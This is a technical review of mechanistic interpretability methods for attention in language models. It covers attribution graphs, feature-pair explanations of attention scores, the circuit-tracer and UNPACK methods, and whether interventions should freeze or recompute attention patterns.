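Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, set out to explain the attention patterns themselves. Before the softmax, an attention score is the product of a query and a key, so it is linear in each of them separately. Suppose that the residual stream at the query token is a sum of features uᵢ with activations aᵢ, and that the stream at the key token is a sum of features wⱼ with activations bⱼ. Then

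score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ wⱼᵀ) / √d + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

Each term belongs to one pair of features, so sorting the terms by size shows which pairs raised or lowered the score most.

A researcher also needs to know which heads to examine, but a single edge in the original graphs can combine many routes. If a model has 12 heads per layer and five layers separate two features, the influence can stay in the residual stream or pass through one of the heads at each layer. This gives 13⁵, or about 371,000, combinations, not counting the different tokens at which a route could stop.

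Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. They obtain the features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few active features. The part of an edge that passes through attention is then a sum over that layer's heads, and they call each head's term its head loading. In the two-head example above, the first head accounts for 1.2 of the 1.8 and the second for 0.6. To explain an edge, a researcher picks the heads with the largest loadings and lists their strongest feature pairs.

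With this solution, influences through MLPs are no longer linear, because the new features sit before and after each MLP instead of replacing it as transcoder features do. These influences may therefore hold only very close to the prompt studied. Kamath and colleagues also tried putting features on the attention layers' outputs and replacing the attention layers altogether, but both approaches left larger errors.

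### What the feature pairs explain

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copy "Sally" respond to two kinds of key feature, one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles. Another group of heads had already marked "Sally" as an aunt's name. Their attention scores come mostly from pairs of a "first name" feature in the query and a "title before a name" feature in the key. The two groups of heads carry out the two steps of induction. The analysis leaves out token positions, which probably matter when a text contains several names with titles.

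To test this account, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads compute their attention scores. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The edit would have had no effect if those heads' attention patterns had been frozen.

They had to edit between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get this result, and they suspect that self-repair by later heads is why they needed so many. When they froze the patterns of all the heads they weren't editing, they needed to edit fewer than half as many to get the same effect. The self-repair studies on IOI didn't report a direct comparison like this, between free and frozen attention after the same kind of edit. The result supports the view that other heads compensate by changing where they attend, even in a commercial model. But the comparison covers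 only one prompt, and it counts edited heads rather than measuring how many logits the compensation restored.

For the multiple-choice question, "correct answer" features in the keys draw attention to option B. This effect is strongest when the query contains features for answering such questions, but part of it comes from the query's constant bias term. The heads therefore seem to attend more to correct answers in any text. Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the "correct answer" features at option B and adding them at A or C. They couldn't trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, because reconstruction errors obscured the inputs from other tokens.

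#### When the choice of head carries the answer

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. On both prompts, the graph shows strong edges from fairly general features at "banana", but these features don't explain the different answers. The prompts differ in which heads carry the edges. What Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match, while discordance heads do so if they don't.

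The feature pairs explain this behaviour. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" do the opposite. Kamath and colleagues edited the queries of these heads on the "yellow" prompt, strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads also distinguish 18+5=23 from 18+6=23. They appear to check whether the numbers are consistent, without the model first computing the correct sum.

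The original graphs add up the contributions of all heads, which hides this mechanism even though the sum includes every value path. A graph can therefore miss part of the computation either by freezing the attention patterns without explaining them or by merging the heads.

In another case, Haiku completes the French for 'the opposite of "small" is' with "grand". Edges from "small" features to "large" features pass through a limited set of heads, whose queries contain "opposite" features. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features in these queries, the model predicted synonyms of "small", such as "faible".

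#### From scores to patterns

A large term in a score doesn't necessarily affect the attention weights, because the softmax depends on the differences between scores. Suppose two tokens have scores of 5 and 4, which give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. A feature pair that contributes 3 to both scores would be the largest term for each token, yet removing it would leave the weights unchanged. Removing a pair that contributes 1 to the first score alone would make the weights equal. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every token, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that kept attention away from the alternatives.

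Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which make the product of query and key depend on the distance between tokens, so part of the score comes from information that isn't in the residual stream. Finally, the edge weights still assume fixed patterns, so they leave out a feature's effect on a pattern, even though the feature pairs explain where that pattern came from.

### Replacing the attention heads too

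Newer graphs contain nodes for attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a tool that generates such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, based on work by the research group OpenMOSS. Transcoders replace the MLPs, and low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) replaces the attention layers. For each Lorsa node, the tool lists the query features, key features and query-key feature pairs that contribute most to its attention.

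In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), each Lorsa head writes along a single direction, and groups of heads share their query and key weights. Because these weights aren't simply copies of the original heads' weights, an explanation of why a Lorsa head attends to a token is a hypothesis about the original model, just as a transcoder feature is a hypothesis about its MLPs.

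### Testing a graph on the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues check it by editing features in the original model. They usually set a group of features to the negative of its normal activation, then compare the changes in later features and the output with the graph. For the sum 36+59, the graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size. Reversing the features for a final 6 changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98, which fits the graph because the tens digit stayed the same. The same edit to the features for a final 9 gave 91. Adding 9 to 9 would explain the 8 in 98, but adding 6 to 6 would suggest 92, not 91.

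These tests keep the attention patterns of the unedited run, as the graph does, so part of the agreement is automatic. If feature A contributes 2 of feature B's total input of 5, reversing A's contribution to −2 must lower that input to 1 as long as the attention patterns and normalisation scales stay constant. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed". The test is informative because it also checks whether the change in B then affects feature C and the output as predicted.

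To measure this more broadly, they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded the changes in later features. The graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured changes. The comparison ignores signs, so it tests whether the graph identifies the strong connections. A connection with the wrong sign could still count as a success.

Ameisen and colleagues also applied the same perturbations to the original model and the local replacement model, with attention frozen in both. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over further layers. Changes in attention can't explain these differences, because the patterns were fixed in both models. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the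 fixed normalisation scales account for much of the error in the size of the changes.

| Test | Attention patterns | What agreement supports |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a group of features in the original model | Frozen | The graph's chains of features, given these patterns |
| Perturb the original and replacement models alike | Frozen in both | The transcoder responds as the MLPs do |
| Edit features in the queries or keys of chosen heads | Recomputed in the chosen heads | The features direct those heads' attention |
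| Repeat a feature edit with nothing frozen | Recomputed everywhere | The prediction also holds when attention can respond |

The last test would complement the first. If later features change as predicted with frozen patterns but not with recomputed ones, the graph describes the value paths correctly but omits an effect on attention. If the prediction fails even with frozen patterns, the error comes from something else, such as the transcoder.

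Success in these tests also depends on the settings. Ameisen and colleagues tried several layer ranges for each edit and used the one with the largest effect on the output. In the acronym example, reversing the feature for "say a word with A in second place" had only a minor effect, and they had to set it to −5 times its normal value to get a clear effect. Edits like these are much better evidence for the direction of a predicted effect than for its size.

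### Options in the circuit-tracer library

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for making these graphs, and *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The graphs' edge weights depend on the base run's attention patterns, so the graphs often miss features that matter for attention. Hanna and colleagues list attribution from attention patterns as a possible addition.

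The library offers three kinds of intervention. Constrained patching, which Ameisen and colleagues use for most of their tests, clamps the MLP outputs within a chosen range of layers. Iterative patching, the default, recomputes the features within the range, so an edit to one feature can change the next, but errors accumulate each time the transcoder encodes and decodes the stream. The third kind measures only direct effects.

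These names describe how each mode treats features and MLPs. Neither the paper nor the project description of *circuit-tracer* specifies whether attention patterns stay frozen in each mode. A study that uses the library should therefore report the attention setting separately.

Gemma-2 2B completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". Hanna and colleagues multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their original value, using a constrained intervention on layers 16 to 21. The most likely answer changed from Austin (44%) to Sacramento (30%). The model predicts a single token in this test, so a researcher could run it once with attention frozen and once with attention recomputed, then compare the results.

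In the other example, they suppressed "Spanish" features while the model continued a Spanish sentence, and it switched to English. An unedited run on the prompt has no attention patterns for words the model hasn't written yet. Patterns from an unedited continuation wouldn't fit either once the new text differs from it. Experiments on generated text therefore test the features under conditions that the graph, with its fixed attention patterns, doesn't cover.

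### Query, key and value paths from one forward pass

A method from May 2026 splits attention scores without training any features. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, work with the model's own heads, MLPs and embeddings. Their method, UNPACK, starts from each component's contribution to the logit of a chosen token and passes this credit backwards:

1. It divides a head's credit among the tokens the head read. In the best-performing version, the shares depend on how far each token's weighted value points in the direction that the head wrote.
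2. It divides the credit further among the earlier components that supplied the head's queries, keys and values, with a third for each of the three branches.
3. It repeats this for every component until the credit reaches the embeddings. MLPs get similar treatment, with neurons in place of tokens.

All of this uses one ordinary forward pass, so there is no edited run in which to freeze or recompute attention patterns. Like an attribution graph, UNPACK takes the patterns from that pass as given, but it also credits the components that produced them.

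The best of the six UNPACK versions tested gave the indirect object more credit than any other token on 97 of 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small.

| Branches followed | Rule for dividing credit | Indirect object ranked first | Ignoring the start token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | Weighted | 2% | 38% |
| Keys only | Vector length | 1% | 55% |
| Keys only | Aligned with output | 21% | 58% |
| Queries, keys and values | Weighted | 64% | 99% |
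| Queries, keys and values | Vector length | 51% | 98% |
| Queries, keys and values | Aligned with output | 97% | 98% |

Without the start token, all three versions that follow every branch do about equally well. The aligned rule helps because heads often give the start token a large weight while copying almost nothing from it. Following only the keys works much worse under every rule.

Ranking the indirect object first is also a fairly easy test, because the model's answer is a copy of that token. A harder test measures how much credit each mention of the repeated name receives for predicting that name. The first mention received 22.2% and the second only 7.3%. In control sentences with three different names, the name in the second mention's position received 23.9% for predicting itself. UNPACK therefore captures the suppression that follows when the model detects a repeated name.

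The method also recovers the routes that Wang and colleagues found by path patching. The S-inhibition heads ranked first among the inputs to the name movers' queries. Among the inputs to the S-inhibition heads' values, duplicate token heads had a median rank of 1 and induction heads a median rank of 2. Previous token heads had a median rank of 3 among the inputs to the induction heads' keys. These rankings exclude heads in layer 0, which receive a lot of credit on almost any sentence, and cover only the branch that the earlier work had identified. Chen and colleagues note that their method can't yet pick out the relevant branch without a prior hypothesis.

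The control sentences, which have no repeated name, give stronger evidence. In these sentences, duplicate token head 3.0 lost 95% of its share of the credit for the S-inhibition heads, and induction head 5.5 lost 92%. S-inhibition head 8.6 lost 59% of its share of the credit for the name movers.

However, credit differs from the effect of an edit. In Case 1 of the toy head, removing the upstream head causes a drop of 3.05 through the query path. UNPACK would assign only about a third of that, roughly 1.0, to the query branch because it weights the three branches equally. It can identify the query path, but the credit it assigns doesn't measure how much of the effect freezing the pattern would remove.

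Chen and colleagues compared part of the method with interventions. They scored each component's contribution to the attention scores in later layers by the standard deviation of that contribution across tokens, since raising every attention score equally leaves the pattern unchanged. They then cut the component off from those layers and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In five Pythia models, the rank correlation between the two measures among components of the same layer was between 0.72 and 0.86. This supports the scores for individual connections, but there is no comparable test of how the method divides credit along whole paths.

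## Arguments for freezing and for recomputing

Attribution graphs need frozen attention patterns because their edges add up only if the patterns are constant. This practical reason to freeze doesn't show that a frozen run measures a component's importance correctly, which depends on the definition of importance.

### The computation that took place

One argument for freezing is that an earlier component's contribution should be measured with the attention patterns the model produced when it answered the prompt. The component helps or hurts the answer given the tokens that later heads attend to. If ablating it moves a later head's attention to other tokens, the new pattern belongs to a computation that never occurred on that prompt.

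The recomputed pattern never occurred on the original prompt, but neither did the edited values, the new MLP activations or the changed normalisation scale. If that were reason enough to freeze the pattern, all of these would have to be frozen too, leaving only the component's direct contribution to the logits. Freezing patterns while letting MLPs respond therefore needs a different justification. Linearity is a good one in a model without MLPs, but a weaker one in a model with them.

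The steps that produced each attention pattern are also part of the computation. An S-inhibition head helps to cause the name movers' patterns, and freezing those patterns leaves this effect out of the measurement. Freezing therefore measures what a component contributed given the patterns, which can be much less than its total contribution.

A defender of freezing could measure the part of the effect that freezing leaves out in two steps, by showing that the component changes the pattern and that the pattern affects the answer. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains why these two results don't establish that the answer depends on the component through the pattern. In his example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks, and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if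 the boulder had never moved.

A later head's attention pattern can depend on an earlier head, and the answer can depend on that pattern, without the earlier head affecting the answer through it. Suppose that removing the earlier head moves the later head's attention from one mention of "Mary" to another with the same value vector. The answer stays the same, although moving the attention to "John" would change it. To test whether the earlier head affects the answer through the pattern, a researcher has to insert the pattern that the removal produces and measure the answer.

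Studying one link by itself can still be useful. Mueller examined a published circuit in Pythia-70M for continuing numbered lists. It included a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item, but didn't show what activates this feature. He repeated the search with the feature's activation as the outcome instead of the logit difference, and found a chain from features for single numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. Similarly, after freezing a head's pattern, a researcher can run a second study with the head's attention score as the outcome.

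### What the model would do without the component

The case for recomputing rests on a different idea of importance, the difference a component makes. Removing the component would change how later heads attend, so their patterns must be recomputed to include that effect.

This idea comes from the counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973. On this theory, an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have occurred without it. Mueller argues that interpretability research mostly takes the theory for granted, although Lewis accepted that something can be a cause without the effect depending on it.

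Two cases with a glass bottle show the difficulty. In the first, which philosophers call overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit the bottle at the same moment. Each rock is enough to break it, so the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. In the second, called preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy had not thrown.

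Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of preemption. He writes that a simple ablation would find the preempting component and miss only the backup. That is true if the backup only partly compensates for the ablated component. In the bottle example, however, the bottle still breaks if Suzy's throw is stopped, and removing all three name mover heads from GPT-2 small hardly lowers its logit difference.

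A recomputed ablation therefore measures the component together with the redundancy of the rest of the network. In Case 2 of the toy head, removing a head that contributes 3 lowers the output by only 1.15 because a backup partly compensates. Without the backup, removing the same head would lower the output by 3, even though the head contributes the same amount in both base runs.

The effect of ablating a head can even change sign. Ablating negative name mover 10.7 normally raises the logit difference, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that it lowers the logit difference by 0.27 when the name movers are also ablated. Although the model without head 10.7 has a definite output, the head's importance depends on what else is ablated.

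Some formal theories of causation deal with preemption by holding part of the situation fixed. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes how Halpern and Pearl's theory uses counterfactuals that leave chosen variables undisturbed. In the bottle example, one can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never touched the bottle. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw counts as a cause. Freezing a backup head's pattern likewise lets a name mover count as a cause, provided that the backup responds through its attention.

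Freezing doesn't help with overdetermination and can make it worse. For example, two upstream heads might each add 4 to g through the queries of the toy head with output 4·tanh(g/2).

| Upstream heads removed | Output, pattern recomputed | Output, pattern frozen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| One | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Both | 0 | 4.00 |

With recomputed patterns, each head seems nearly irrelevant, but removing both shows that they matter. With frozen patterns, even removing both has no effect.

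It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of similar components usually add up, so each component has a measurable effect, like the 0.14 in the table. But a circuit search that discards small effects would discard this one. Mueller recommends ablating sets of components, and also injecting a component's activation into runs where it is normally absent.

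Recomputing is still appropriate for practical questions. Someone who wants to prune a head needs to know how the model will behave without it, including what the backups will do. The objection applies when a researcher treats a small recomputed effect as evidence that the head did little in the base run.

### States the model could not compute

Another argument against freezing is that it can put a head in a state that no input could produce. In an ordinary forward pass, a head's attention pattern is computed from its queries and keys. If an edit changes the queries and keys but the researcher keeps the old pattern, the pattern no longer matches them. The model's behaviour in that state may be poor evidence about how it normally works.

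If a head would have computed the same attention pattern anyway, freezing that pattern changes nothing. Frozen and recomputed results can therefore differ only if at least one head has a frozen pattern that it would not have computed from its current inputs. This mismatch is a problem for freezing even when it is small.

The usual reply is that ablation and patching create unnatural states too. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for patches that replace some coordinates of a state. Suppose the natural states for one class fill a disc of radius r. A patch combines the horizontal coordinate of a state at the right edge with the vertical coordinate of a state at the top. The result lies about 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc, although each coordinate occurs in natural states. Enough patches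 of this kind will produce a state outside any natural region except a box aligned with the axes.

They also measured the shift in practice for mean-difference patching, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and DAS. With all three methods, the edited states were further from the natural ones than natural states are from each other.

Like the coordinate patch, a frozen pattern with edited values combines ordinary parts in an unusual way. Recomputing the pattern avoids this mismatch, but the new pattern may come from a residual stream that never occurs naturally. In that case, the unnatural edit can also change where later heads attend, which freezing would have prevented.

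The reply shows that recomputed runs have a similar fault, but that doesn't justify adding another one. A better test, from Grant and colleagues, is whether the unnatural state matters for the claim. They call a divergence harmless if it has no effect on the computation in question, and pernicious if it activates pathways that are inactive on natural inputs.

One of their examples is a small network whose score is positive for class A and zero for class B. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B state makes the score positive, as intended. For one of the two class B inputs, however, the whole score comes from a hidden unit that is inactive on every natural input. Moving the patched state back among the natural class A states switches the unit off and returns the score to zero.

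Freezing an attention pattern could send an MLP an input that it never normally receives. For example, an edit might change a token so much that a later head would stop attending to it, but with the pattern frozen, the head keeps copying the token. This is a serious problem for a claim about what the edited model would do. It is less serious for a claim about how the content affects the answer under the old pattern, because that claim already assumes that pattern, though the MLP's unusual response could still distort the size of the effect.

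Grant and colleagues advise researchers to report how far their interventions diverge and to test them in several contexts, since an edit that looks harmless in one context can change the answer in another. For frozen attention, a researcher could also report how far each frozen pattern is from the one the head would have computed. Checking the size of the edit isn't enough, because, as Tanyel and Ayvaz point out, a patch along a learned direction can open a hidden pathway even though it moves the state no further than the whole-state patch does.

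### The dispute over dormant pathways

Researchers dispute whether the pathways found by patching along learned directions are real discoveries. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that has three hidden units. The network copies its input x to the first and third units and always leaves the second at zero. Its output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The first unit therefore has no effect on the output, even though it varies with x, and the second would affect the output only if it were changed from zero.

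Patching from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1, along a direction that mixes the first two units equally, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 5. This has the same effect on the output as patching the third unit, which carries the signal in normal runs, but it works by activating the dormant second unit.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case on the IOI task. They trained two DAS directions to carry the position of the names, one in the layer 8 MLP and one in the residual stream after that layer. Both sites are at the last token, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. In the table, a fall of 100% means the average logit difference drops to zero, and a negative number means it rises.

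| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the MLP's output matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

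The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part that can't influence the output is removed, while the residual direction keeps most of its effect in the corresponding test. Makelov and colleagues therefore call the MLP direction an illusion and the residual direction faithful. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which suggests that such directions don't depend on anything the MLP has learned.

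*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects this description. It applies the test to the third unit of the toy network, which both sides regard as the genuine route. When the part that has no effect on the output is removed, a patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine route also fails the test.

This result depends on the length of the vector used for patching. Wu and colleagues shorten the direction when they remove part of it, and then patch along the shortened vector. If they restored it to unit length, the patch would give the full 5, but so would patching along the supposedly illusory direction, because only one direction in the hidden layer reaches the output. With the shortened vectors, the illusory direction keeps more of its effect than the genuine one, 40% against 20%. Neither version of the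 test distinguishes the genuine direction from the illusory one in this network.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. In their view, a patch that flips 4.2% of the answers has failed to find the variable. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the fall in logit difference is the better measure, because several components often share a signal and three such shifts together would change the answer. If someone established a case, Wu and colleagues would treat it as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

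The first row of the table doesn't depend on the disputed test. Copying everything that the MLP computed on the other prompt slightly strengthens the original answer, so the MLP's own response doesn't produce the change of answer on these prompts. The response could still contain two signals that cancel each other, which Makelov and colleagues consider unlikely but don't rule out.

Freezing attention wouldn't settle whether the MLP patch's effect is illusory. The patch changes the MLP's output along the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, and the residual direction is closely aligned with it. Freezing the name movers' patterns would therefore probably remove most of both the supposedly illusory MLP effect and the supposedly faithful residual effect. A frozen run can show that an effect passes through attention, but not that the network normally uses that route.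 Comparing the effect with that of patching the whole state at the same site, with attention recomputed, gives better evidence of whether it does. Tanyel and Ayvaz make this comparison and leave open whether to call the remaining effect an illusion.

### Reporting both results

If freezing removes only the part of the effect that passes through attention weights, the difference between the recomputed and frozen effects should measure that part. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting both effects for every learned direction, along with the effect of the whole state at the same site. Inside the network, this takes at most five patched forward passes per test pair.

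The size of this difference depends on which run supplies the frozen patterns, as in Case 3 of the toy head, and this choice can even change the direction of the effect. Suppose an edit raises a head's weight on a token from 0.2 to 0.7 and changes that token's value from −2 to 2, while all other values are zero. The output rises from −0.4 to 1.4, a gain of 1.8.

| Source of the frozen pattern | Gain with the pattern frozen | Remainder attributed to attention |
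|---|---|---|
| Base run | 0.8 | +1.0 |
| Edited run | 2.8 | −1.0 |

More attention to the token helps if the token has its new value and hurts if it has its old value. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare this to a medical study in which alcohol appeared to promote a stomach infection in younger people and prevent it in older people.

Averaging the two remainders would give zero here and hide a large dependence on attention. Reporting both is more informative because it shows how much the choice of run matters. If they differ widely, no single percentage "through attention" describes the result.

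A small difference between the frozen and recomputed results also doesn't show that attention stayed the same, because the effects of shifts in different heads can cancel. Freezing each head separately would reveal these shifts.

### Choosing a convention

| Question | Convention | Additional check |
|---|---|---|
| What will the model do if someone removes or edits this component? | Recomputed patterns | Repeat on other kinds of prompt |
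| What does the component contribute, given where later heads attended? | Frozen patterns from the base run | Compare each frozen pattern with the one the head would have computed |
| What does the component write straight to the logits? | All later components and the final scale frozen | None, since the contribution is a single term in a sum |
| Does the component steer a later head's attention? | Edit only that head's queries or keys and recompute its pattern | Measure the answer as well as the attention |
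| Did the component do work that a backup would otherwise have done? | Freeze the backup's pattern | Test for repair by MLPs and normalisation |
| Are several components each sufficient? | Recomputed patterns | Ablate them separately and together |
| How much of the effect passes through attention weights? | Both recomputed and frozen patterns | Take the frozen patterns from each run in turn |
| Does the network normally use a learned direction at this site? | Recomputed patterns | Patch the whole state at the same site |
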